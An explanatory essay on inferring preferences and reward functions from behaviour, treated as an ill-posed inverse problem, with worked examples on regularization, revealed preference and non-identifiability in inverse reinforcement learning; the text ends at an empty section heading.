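# Inferring values from behaviour as an ill-posed inverse problem, and what regularization assumes

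## Inverse problems and the inference of values from behaviour

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from what they do. A labour economist does it when she watches workers choose between job offers and estimates what a shorter commute is worth to them. An engineer does it when he records expert drivers and infers a reward function, which assigns each situation and action a number for how much the driver wants it, so that a machine can pursue the same ends. Both assume a rule by which wants produce choices, then use it to work back from the choices to the wants. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, and they have studied for more than a century how such problems go wrong and what one has to assume to solve them.

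Deblurring a photograph is an everyday example of an inverse problem. Anyone who knows the scene and how far the lens was out of focus can calculate the blurred picture, because each point in it is a weighted average of neighbouring points in the scene. Calculating effects from causes in this way is the forward problem, and the rule for doing it is the forward map. The inverse problem is to recover the scene from the blurred picture. Averaging has almost erased the fine detail, so recovering it means multiplying what remains by a very large factor, which also multiplies the noise from the camera's sensor. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, point out that sharpening such a picture is mathematically the same as running the flow of heat backwards in time.

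### Hadamard's three conditions

In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out what makes a problem well-posed. Write $u$ for the unknown, $f$ for the data and $A$ for the forward map, so that $f = Au$. In the version that Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, teach, the conditions are:

1. Existence: for every possible set of data, some $u$ produces it.
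2. Uniqueness: no more than one $u$ produces it.
3. Stability: $u$ varies continuously with the data.

A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed.

No exact solution exists when measurements disagree. If a parcel is weighed twice and the readings are 1.0 and 1.2 kilograms, no single weight accounts for both. The usual remedy is to accept the weight that comes closest, which is 1.1 kilograms if closeness means the smallest sum of squared errors. Many mathematicians do not worry about existence. *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (2024) explains that people take it for granted that there is a cause to find, because the data came from some forward process. This is safe for a parcel, but for a person it means assuming that a reward function lies behind the behaviour.

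Uniqueness fails when there are fewer equations than unknowns, as in a medical scan that takes X-rays from too few angles.

Instability is easiest to see in numbers. The equations

$$x + y = 2, \qquad x + 1.001y = 2.001$$

have exactly one solution, (1, 1). Change the last figure from 2.001 to 2.002, a difference of one part in two thousand, and the solution becomes (0, 2). One unknown has vanished and the other has doubled. The two equations are so nearly the same that only their tiny difference separates $x$ from $y$, and any error in the data lands on that difference.

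Strictly speaking, this pair of equations satisfies Hadamard's third condition, continuity. As Bednarski and Roith note, linear problems with finitely many unknowns never violate continuity. They can only be ill-conditioned, so that small errors in the data may grow by a large but finite factor (about 4,000 here, in the worst case). Their standard example of a problem with infinitely many unknowns, where continuity does fail, is recovering a rate of change from a running total, such as a car's speed from its recorded position. If the record contains an added ripple only 0.001 high that completes 1,000 waves per unit of time, the calculated speed is wrong by up to 6.28. As the ripple gets finer at the same height, the error grows without limit. In practice the distinction matters less, because an error multiplied by 4,000 usually makes the result useless.

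### Regularization

The common cure is to add something to the problem that was not in the data. Suppose a tenant pays 400 a month for a flat with one garden and two bedrooms, and suppose the rent is exactly what the flat is worth to her. Let $x$ be the worth of the garden and $y$ the worth of a bedroom, both in hundreds. All that her behaviour reveals is

$$x + 2y = 4,$$

and infinitely many pairs satisfy it. One way to choose is to take the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0.8, 1.6). Another is to take the pair with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is (0, 2). Either rule is a regularizer: an added penalty, constraint or normalization that selects one solution or steadies it.

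Both answers fit the rent perfectly, but one implies that the tenant likes her garden and the other that it is worth nothing to her. If an adviser were asked what she would pay for three bedrooms and no garden, the answer would be 480 or 600, depending on which rule the adviser had used.

The sum of squares is less neutral than it looks, even though, unlike the other rule, it leaves neither unknown at zero. For a single equation, the smallest sum of squares always makes the unknowns proportional to their coefficients, so the bedroom comes out at twice the garden because the flat has two bedrooms and one garden. Had she paid the same for two gardens and one bedroom, the garden would have come out at twice the bedroom. This pattern follows from the penalty and isn't plausible as psychology.

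The best-known regularizer puts the penalty and the fit to the data into one formula. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proposed it in 1963:

$$\min_u \; \|Au - f\|^2 + \alpha \|u\|^2.$$

The first term is the misfit, the squared distance between the data and what $u$ would have produced. The second is the squared size of $u$, multiplied by a positive number $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ makes the answer follow the data closely, errors included; a large one pulls the answer towards zero, whatever the data are. Applied to the unstable pair of equations, the formula gives these values of $(x, y)$, rounded to two places:

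| $\alpha$ | Last figure 2.001 | Last figure 2.002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no penalty) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 0.00000001 | (1.00, 1.00) | (0.04, 1.96) |
| 0.01 | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 100 | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.04) |

At $\alpha = 0.01$, the jump disappears, but the one figure that separated (1, 1) from (0, 2) also loses nearly all its influence. If the truth was (0, 2), the method now returns a stable but wrong answer.

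Schönlieb and Shumaylov state a theorem for linear forward maps with finitely many unknowns. If the penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola in every direction, then for any $\alpha$ above zero a minimizing $u$ exists, is unique and varies continuously with the data, so all of Hadamard's conditions hold again. The squared size is strongly convex, but the sum of absolute values is not, and for $x + y = 2$ it leaves a tie between (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and every point in between.

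By the same theorem, as the errors in the data shrink to zero and $\alpha$ shrinks with them at a suitable rate, the answers converge to the solution with the smallest penalty among all those that fit the error-free data. For the tenant, that solution is (0.8, 1.6), regardless of how much she actually values gardens. Better measurement therefore removes the instability, but the penalty still determines which of the equally good fits is chosen.

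People who sharpen photographs learned that choosing a penalty means making an assumption about the scene. One popular penalty adds up the squared differences in brightness between neighbouring points, which favours smooth pictures. Schönlieb and Shumaylov prove, for a one-dimensional image, that a reconstruction with a finite penalty of this kind cannot contain a sharp jump. If the photograph shows a building against the sky, the penalty rules out the correct image. Researchers replaced it with total variation, which penalizes the overall amount of change and allows edges. They could tell that the old penalty was wrong because they already knew that buildings have sharp edges.

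Tikhonov's answer can also be interpreted in terms of probability. Suppose the errors in the data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the prior over the unknowns, held before seeing any data, is a Gaussian centred on zero. Bednarski and Roith show that the most probable $u$, given the data, is then exactly Tikhonov's answer, with $\alpha$ equal to the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the prior. Using the formula on the tenant therefore means acting as if gardens and bedrooms were both probably worth close to nothing, and equally likely to differ from zero by any given amount.

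That ratio contains the size of the errors. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, a 2026 paper, cites an older proof that nobody can solve an ill-posed problem without knowing and using the error level of the data. A camera's maker can measure that level. For a person, the error is how far her choices stray from what she wants, and measuring that requires already knowing what she wants.

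### Decision processes

The tenant made one choice, but most behaviour is a series of choices, each of which affects which choices come next. Economists and computer scientists both use the Markov decision process as the standard description of such behaviour. For someone travelling to work, a state is her situation at one moment, including where she is, what time it is and whether the bridge is open. An action is something she can do there, such as turning left. The transitions give the probability of each next state after each action. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards; at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

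A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of each action in each state. It is the behaviour to be explained. The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward that someone who follows it can expect from a given state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The value of a single action, written $Q(s,a)$, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

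In the notation of inverse problems, the unknown $u$ is now the reward function, the data $f$ are the policy, and the forward map $A$ is a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how the person gets from rewards to actions. An observer sees only a finite record of choices, not the policy itself. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) therefore separates two steps. The first estimates the policy by counting how often the person takes each action in each state, and the second infers the reward from that policy. Given a long enough record that visits every state, the estimated policy approaches the true one. The non-uniqueness arises in the second step, so more data do not remove it. The forward map is also no longer linear, so theorems about linear maps can guide the analysis but are not guaranteed to hold.

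### Three behavioural models

In the oldest model, the person is optimal, meaning that in each state she takes an action with the highest value, counting everything that follows. If tea is worth 2 to her and coffee 1, she always drinks tea. She would do the same if coffee were worth 1.99, but if it were worth 2.01 she would never drink tea. Under this model, her behaviour therefore shows which option is best for her, but not by how much.

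A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the value of the action if all later choices were optimal, and $\lambda$ sets how random her choices are. She drinks tea 73% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, about 98% at $\lambda = 0.25$, and just over half the time at $\lambda = 10$. An observer who knows that $\lambda = 1$ can infer from the 73% that she values tea exactly 1 more than coffee. This inference relies on the assumed pattern of her errors. If she errs as the formula describes, the strength of her preference is easier to infer than that of a person who never errs.

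In the entropy-regularized model, also known as maximum causal entropy, the person maximizes her expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of her choices at every step. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Cao and colleagues show that the resulting policy is the same exponential rule, except that the value of an action now includes the entropy bonuses still to come. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the policy approaches that of the optimal model.

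Many papers treat the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularized models as one. They are the same for a single isolated choice, but they differ over several steps. Suppose a visitor chooses between two doors. The left one leads to a room with a single chair, worth 1, and the right one to a room with two chairs, each worth 1, where she may sit in either. With no discounting and $\lambda = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational visitor values both doors at 1 and opens each half the time. For an entropy-regularized visitor, the right door is worth about 1.69, because the free choice between two chairs adds 0.69 of entropy, so she opens it two times in three. An observer who sees someone open the right door two times in three would conclude from the entropy-regularized model that all the chairs are equally good, and from the Boltzmann model that the chairs on the right are better by 0.69.

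The same formula can fit two different accounts of how a person chooses. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the entropy-regularized model, at a matching scale, is the same as the dynamic discrete choice model that economists use. In the economists' model, the person never chooses at random. She always takes the best option, but her wants vary from moment to moment because of influences that the observer can't see and that follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel). If she drank coffee one day, she wanted coffee that day. Both models give the same probability for every possible record of behaviour, so no such record can distinguish them.

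### Why the reward, and not just a copy

Reproducing what someone does doesn't require inferring a reward function. One can fit the policy directly, which is called imitation learning or behavioural cloning and doesn't assume that the person is pursuing anything. The reward function is useful when circumstances change. A record of a commuter crossing a bridge every morning contains nothing about what she will do when the bridge closes, but her reward function and an updated map can be used to predict it.

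*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of car taxes in Denmark. The country has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data provide almost no evidence of what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The value of these results depends on whether the estimated preferences are the real ones. The finding that most citizens were better off also requires an estimate of preferences, because a model that only copies behaviour has no measure of welfare.

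The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in route planning. Google's researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes it recommended were 16 to 24% better on the company's measure of quality.

Advice is a further reason to infer values rather than just copy behaviour. A copy of a driver who always misses her turning also misses it, whereas a helper who knew where she wanted to go could mention it. But prediction and advice need a more specific solution to the inverse problem than imitation does. Any reward function that reproduces the behaviour is enough for imitation. Cao and colleagues stress that prediction in a changed environment may require the specific rewards the person faces, because two reward functions that fit every choice so far can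 predict different choices next, as the two readings of the tenant did for the flat without a garden.

### Early history

Researchers long dismissed problems that failed Hadamard's conditions as physically irrelevant, according to *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, a 2025 survey. General methods for solving them date from the early 1960s, with the work of Tikhonov and, independently, David Phillips. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could watch an optimal controller and recover the costs it was minimizing. He worked out the case of linear systems with quadratic costs, which *Inverse stochastic optimal controls*, a 2020 paper, describes as the first detailed analysis of its kind. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998. Cao and colleagues credit Russell with observing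 that the problem is ill-posed even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, because a reward function that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal and so fits any behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and gave the first algorithms for choosing among them. They called the size of that set "degeneracy" and treated it as the key issue. As a natural heuristic, they proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

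## When no reward function fits the behaviour

Hadamard's first condition, existence, requires that some reward function account for the person's behaviour. Whether it holds depends mostly on which reward functions the observer allows. If the observer allows all of them, the condition is usually trivially met.

### Models that fit everything

Under the optimal model, the constant reward that Russell pointed out fits any behaviour. Even if it is excluded, some reward function still fits any person who always does the same thing in the same situation. A reward of 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for every other action makes her policy the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call the question of whether a reward function exists for a single policy of this kind "rather trivial".

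The entropy-regularized model is almost as accommodating. Cao and colleagues prove that every policy that gives each action some probability is optimal for some reward function. One formula that always works is

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s).$$

If a cyclist turns left at a junction 90% of the time and $\lambda = 1$, the formula assigns a reward of −0.11 to turning left and −2.30 to turning right. The exponentials of these rewards are the original probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1. Because the probabilities add up to 1 in every state, every state has a value of log 1 = 0. Future states therefore add nothing to the calculation, and the model predicts the same 90%. The formula would work just as well for someone who chose by tossing a coin. It fails only for an action that the person never takes, which would need a reward of minus infinity.

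A model that can fit any behaviour can't be refuted, so a good fit is no evidence that the person is pursuing anything. To test whether they are, an observer has to rule out some reward functions in advance and accept that the remaining ones won't explain all behaviour.

### Afriat's test

Economists can test precisely whether a utility function fits a shopper's purchases. They assume that the function is fixed, giving each bundle of goods a number that doesn't depend on prices. They also assume local nonsatiation, which means that close to any bundle there is another that the shopper would like more. This excludes the constant function.

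Suppose a consumer buys the bundle $x_t$ at prices $p_t$. If another bundle would have cost no more, her purchase reveals that she likes $x_t$ at least as much. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, she must like $x_t$ more, because she could have bought the cheaper one and used the change to improve on it. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that no cycle of these comparisons include a strict one. If a chain of comparisons leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$, then $x_t$ must not have been strictly cheaper than $x_s$ at prices $p_s$.

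In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that the following statements are equivalent for any finite record of purchases:

1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function fits the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers $U_t$ and $\mu_t > 0$ such that $U_s \le U_t + \mu_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$ for every pair of occasions.
4. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits the record.

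In the third statement, $U_t$ is the utility of what she bought and $\mu_t$ is what a little more money would have been worth to her. A computer can check these inequalities quickly because they are linear. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) calls it remarkable that an assumption as weak as nonsatiation leads to a utility function with much stronger properties. One of these is concavity, which means roughly that she likes mixtures at least as much as extremes. Any finite record of purchases that contradicts concavity also contradicts utility maximization altogether, so concavity is a harmless convention in this setting.

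Utility maximization itself is a testable hypothesis, and two shopping trips are enough to refute it:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Bought | Spent | Cost of the other day's bundle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | 5 | 4 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's bundle for less, so she must prefer Monday's. On Tuesday the reverse holds. In the inequalities, Tuesday's utility would have to be lower than Monday's by at least $\mu_{Mon}$, and Monday's lower than Tuesday's by at least $\mu_{Tue}$, which is impossible, so no locally nonsatiated utility function fits these purchases.

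Afriat also proposed a measure of how severe such a contradiction is, which economists call the critical cost efficiency index. It counts a comparison only if the other bundle cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) defines the index as the supremum (the upper limit) of the values of $e$ at which no contradiction remains. Here the shopper spent 5 on each day, and the other bundle cost 4. At any $e$ above 0.8 both comparisons count and conflict, but at 0.8 each amounts only to a tie, so her index is 0.8.

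*Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal one even though GARP fails, if a bundle the shopper passed over cost exactly what she spent. Suppose that at prices (1, 1) she buys (1, 1) when (2, 0) costs the same, and at prices (2, 1) she buys (2, 0) for 4 when (1, 1) costs 3. These choices contradict each other, but the contradiction disappears for any $e$ below 1.

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) tested how consistently 1,182 Dutch adults make choices. In each of 25 choices, participants divided points between two accounts at a randomly drawn exchange rate, knowing that only one account, picked with equal odds, would pay out. The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the contradictions. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version, even though they made 50 choices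 and so had more chances to contradict themselves. Among the Dutch households, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more wealth, and controlling for further differences between households changed this little. The researchers interpret the index as a measure of decision-making skill.

Someone who put every point into the same account each time would score 1, because she would be maximizing the points in that account. But the accounts were equally likely to pay, so she would often be buying points in the more expensive account when the cheaper one was just as good. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts swapped, as though the participant had made that choice too. The average index fell to 0.733. Requiring people to treat equally likely accounts alike makes the model easier to refute, and their choices fit it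 less well.

The test also needs suitable data. If a shopper's income varies while prices stay the same, and she always spends everything, she can't violate GARP whatever she buys.

### Steering rules that no quadratic cost explains

Kalman found a similar limit in control engineering. He asked which feedback rules minimize some weighted sum of squared deviations from a target and squared effort. For linear systems with one control variable, he proved that a stable rule does so if and only if the absolute value of its "return difference", which is one plus the gain around the feedback loop, is at least one at all frequencies. This means the feedback has to reduce the effect of variations in the system's components.

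A simple case shows why a perfectly workable rule can fail. Imagine a driver reversing a trailer. If she does nothing, its deviation $x$ from a straight line grows at the rate $x$. She steers against it with strength $kx$, so the deviation changes at the rate $(1-k)x$, and any $k$ above 1 brings the trailer back. Starting from a deviation of 1, the totals over time are:

| Strength $k$ | Total squared deviation | Total squared effort |
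| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Steering at 2 results in less deviation and less total effort than steering at 1.5, because the gentler correction lets the deviation last longer. No weighting of deviation and effort can therefore make 1.5 the best choice. Kalman's condition also rules out 1.5, because it requires the return difference to have an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency, and at frequency zero that value is $k - 1 = 0.5$.

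The obstacle disappears if the cost may also include products of deviation and effort. Zanon and Bemporad (2020) prove in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* that every stabilizing linear rule is then optimal for some quadratic cost. One of their proofs starts from a cost that, for this driver, would be $(u + 1.5x)^2$, where $u$ is her steering. This cost is zero exactly when she steers at strength 1.5, so it penalizes only departures from her own rule and, like $\lambda \log \pi$, restates her behaviour as a preference.

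In the NASA report *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked what human operators optimize when they keep a machine on course. They warned that if the loss function can be chosen freely, any control system can count as optimal, even an unstable one. They therefore adopted Kalman's restrictions and applied them to published models of human operators. The results were inconclusive, although some trends were consistent with the idea that operators optimize something.

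### Wants that depend on more than the present

Most value learning also restricts reward functions to depend only on the current state and action, which excludes some ordinary desires.

Suppose a commuter likes variety. If she takes the bus to work she wants the train home, and vice versa, but she doesn't mind which comes first. Let $b_1$ and $t_1$ be the rewards for bus and train in the morning, and $b_2$ and $t_2$ those for the evening. The two varied days must be equally good, so $b_1 + t_2 = t_1 + b_2 = M$. Adding these gives $(b_1 + b_2) + (t_1 + t_2) = 2M$, so at least one of the two monotonous days must be worth $M$ or more. No choice of the four numbers therefore makes the varied days strictly best. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract version of this example. It proves that no Markov reward function can express some goals,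 whether they are described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events.

An observer who only counts her actions in each state would not notice the problem. If she takes the bus to work on half her days, she also takes it home on half of them, and four equal rewards fit those frequencies perfectly. But the fitted model predicts that she will take the bus both ways one day in four, which she never does.

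Including her morning journey in the evening state solves this problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the results of Abel and colleagues concern rewards defined on the environment's own states. But each detail the observer adds to the state makes the model harder to refute. If the state includes her entire history, no state occurs twice, and any record of her behaviour fits some reward function.

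If the set of states is fixed, a computer can efficiently check whether a suitable reward function exists, much as it can check GARP. Abel and colleagues give algorithms that construct such a function or determine that none exists. They ran one on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

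Skalse and Abate look at how people might rank whole policies, including suboptimal ones, and identify three kinds of ranking that reward functions mostly cannot express.

**Several objectives.** A parent may judge plans by how the worse-off child fares, or put safety strictly before speed. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking based on several objectives only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of those objectives. A weighted sum trades objectives at a fixed rate, so a large enough gain in speed would compensate for a loss of safety.

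**Aversion to risk.** Suppose a freelancer cares about the square root of her total earnings, so that extra money matters less the more she has already made. The value of her next job then depends on what she has earned so far, which separate rewards for each job cannot capture. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two reward functions that rank all conceivable sequences the same way can differ in their totals only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. This rules out a square root. They acknowledge exceptions in particular environments, such as one where each situation can arise in only one way, but a reward function built for such an environment would not carry over to another.

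A traveller may insist on always being able to get home, whether or not they actually go. In a given city, an observer can represent this with a reward function that penalizes every place with no route home. If a bridge closes and changes which places those are, the penalties become wrong. According to Skalse and Abate, a suitable reward function exists for each environment, but a single one works in all of them only if the preference doesn't really depend on what is possible. This defeats a main purpose of inferring a reward function, which is to predict behaviour after a change.

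### Accepting the closest fit

When no reward function fits the behaviour exactly, the usual approach is to accept the closest fit and treat the remaining mismatch as error. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) describes such a procedure for control rules, which first tests whether a suitable cost function exists and, if none does, computes an approximate one.

Afriat's index supports the same repair. According to *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), an index of 0.8 means that some utility function rates each purchase at least as highly as anything that cost up to 80% of what the shopper spent. For the apples and pears, one such function is the smaller of $x + 2y$ and $2x + y$, where $x$ is the number of apples and $y$ the number of pears. Both of her bundles are worth 4, but with the same money she could have reached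 5, for example by buying three apples and one pear on Monday. On this account, she wasted a fifth of her budget. Choi and colleagues also use the word "waste" for the losses they calculate.

Which solution is closest depends on how one measures distance. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), which applies these tests to a language model, lists several alternatives to Afriat's index. One of them, the Houtman-Maks index, is based on the largest consistent part of the record. For the shopper, that means discarding either Monday's or Tuesday's purchase, and the two options are equally close by this measure. Discarding Tuesday's implies that she prefers the bundle with more pears, while discarding Monday's implies that she prefers the one with more apples.

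Alternatively, she may have made no mistake. On both days she bought more of whichever fruit cost more, perhaps because she took a high price as a sign of quality. Her utility would then depend on prices, which Afriat's test does not allow. If the observer does allow it, any record fits as long as the same prices never occur twice. Choi and colleagues list several reasons why people violate GARP. They may slip when calculating or clicking, use simplified rules, respond to how a choice is framed, or have preferences that depend on something the experimenters did not record. In the last case the index is the same, but it does not measure waste. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) cites work that derives the index from just-noticeable differences instead, which would make a low score a sign of coarse perception.

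Boltzmann rationality makes the repair within the forward map by giving every action some probability, so no finite record is impossible. This is useful because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out, a learning algorithm may have no defined response to data that its model rules out. But the model also treats whatever the permitted reward functions cannot express as randomness. When it is fitted to the commuter, it implies that she is indifferent between bus and train and picks one at random each time. An adviser who relied on it would see no objection to sending her both ways by bus.

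Observers can sometimes check whether the remainder is noise. Independent random errors should not form a pattern, so if a commuter never repeats her morning choice in the evening, that is strong evidence that the model has left something out. Observers cannot tell from the pattern alone whether she wants variety or has a habit she would be glad to lose.

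## When many reward functions fit equally well

Hadamard's second condition, uniqueness, requires that at most one solution fit the data. Even when the observer knows the right behavioural model and the person's exact policy, and has found a reward function that fits, infinitely many others generally fit just as well. Some differ from it in ways that never matter, but others imply something different about what the person would do, or what would be good for her, if her circumstances changed.

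### When she always takes the best action

Ng and Russell's description of the reward functions that fit an optimal person, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is an inequality. They assumed that rewards depend only on the state, so the reward function is a list $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when she follows her own policy, and $P_a$ the table when she takes action $a$ in every state. Her policy is optimal if and only if

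$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The factor $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value function of her policy. Multiplying it by $P_\pi - P_a$ gives the expected value of the next state under her own action minus the expected value under $a$. The reward of the present state drops out because she receives it whatever she does. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the inequality this way from Bellman's optimality condition.

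A person divides her time between two towns, A and B. Each month she either stays or moves to the other town, and her discount factor is 0.5. If she always leaves A and stays in B, the inequality reduces to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. B may be worth the same to her as A, slightly more, or a million times more.

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) aims to recover the whole set of suitable reward functions. If rewards may also depend on the action, the set consists of all functions of the form

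$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - G(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. $V$ can be any function of the state. $G$ is what she would lose by taking action $a$, which is zero for the action she takes and any non-negative number for the others. With two towns and two actions there are four rewards to find, and the formula has four adjustable numbers: $V(A)$, $V(B)$ and one loss in each town. Observing her perfectly has ruled out some combinations of rewards, but it has not reduced the number of dimensions in which they can vary.

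### One free number per state

In the entropy-regularized model, the frequencies of her choices carry more information. The logarithm of the choice rule is

$$\lambda \log \pi(a|s) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s),$$

where $V$ is her value function, including the entropy bonuses. Rearranging gives the formula in the main theorem of Cao and colleagues:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

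They prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$, this is the only reward function that produces the policy and has $v$ as its value function.

The rearrangement shows that any reward function that fits must have this form, with its own value function as $v$. Conversely, if the formula defines the rewards for any chosen $v$, the value of an action is $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$. The exponential rule turns these values back into the probabilities $\pi(a|s)$, and because those add up to 1, the value of the state is $v(s)$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, no other value function satisfies the same equations.

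Her policy therefore determines the first term of the formula but does not constrain $v$. Setting $v = 0$ gives the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a|s)$, which restates behaviour as a preference.

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state.

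Economists knew of this ambiguity earlier. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that two reward functions in a dynamic discrete choice model give the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a term of this kind. The ambiguity doesn't depend on the entropy bonus either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves exactly the same kinds of ambiguity.

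These proofs mostly concern finite lists of states and actions, but a driver's speed and steering angle vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general spaces of states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two reward functions produce the same distribution of behaviour if and only if they differ by a term of the form $v(s) - \mathbb{E}[v(s')]$, where $v$ may change from step to step, plus arbitrary changes in situations that arise with zero probability. With infinitely many states, behaviour leaves a whole function undetermined instead of a list of numbers. The formula has no discount factor because the paper's model does not discount.

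They also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and comfort. Some combinations of weights may have no effect on behaviour, and which ones these are doesn't depend on the person's actual weights. An observer can therefore work out from the environment and the features alone what the person's behaviour won't reveal about her weights.

### The two towns

Now suppose that the person with two towns is entropy-regularized, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ as before. When she is in A she sets off for B 80% of the time, and when she is in B she stays 80% of the time. Every reward function that fits has the form

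$$
\begin{aligned}
R(A, \text{stay}) &= \log 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{2} v(A), \\
R(A, \text{switch}) &= \log 0.8 + v(A) - \tfrac{1}{2} v(B), \\
R(B, \text{stay}) &= \log 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2} v(B), \\
R(B, \text{switch}) &= \log 0.2 + v(B) - \tfrac{1}{2} v(A).
\end{aligned}
$$

There are two free numbers, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$. Raising both by the same amount adds a constant to every reward, which is harmless, so only the difference between them matters.

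Most people would conclude from her behaviour that she prefers B. That conclusion adds something to the data, and a change in her situation shows how much. Suppose the border between the towns closes. She can still set off, but guards turn her back and she starts the next month where she was. The table shows three reward functions from the family, what each implies about being locked in, and how often each predicts she would still set off from A.

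| | $v(A)=0$, $v(B)=0$ | $v(A)=2$, $v(B)=0$ | $v(A)=0$, $v(B)=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for staying in A | −1.61 | −0.61 | −1.61 |
| Reward for setting off from A | −0.22 | 1.78 | −1.22 |
| Reward for staying in B | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Reward for setting off from B | −1.61 | −2.61 | 0.39 |
| Value of being locked in A | 0 | 3.73 | −1.41 |
| Value of being locked in B | 0 | −0.27 | 2.59 |
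| Chance of setting off when locked in A | 80% | 92% | 60% |

All three predict the same behaviour while the border is open. Under the first, she would not mind which town she was locked in. Under the second, being locked in A is much better, and under the third, being locked in B is. Being locked in A is better whenever $v(A)$ is greater than $v(B)$, and her behaviour contains no information about which is greater.

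The second reward function could describe a real person who loves the journey from A to B and dislikes the journey back. She often leaves A because she enjoys the trip, and she stays in B because the only way out is the trip she dislikes. An adviser who had seen her leave A four times in five, and had to choose where she should be when the border closed, would choose B. That would be a serious mistake if the second reward function is the correct one.

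### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

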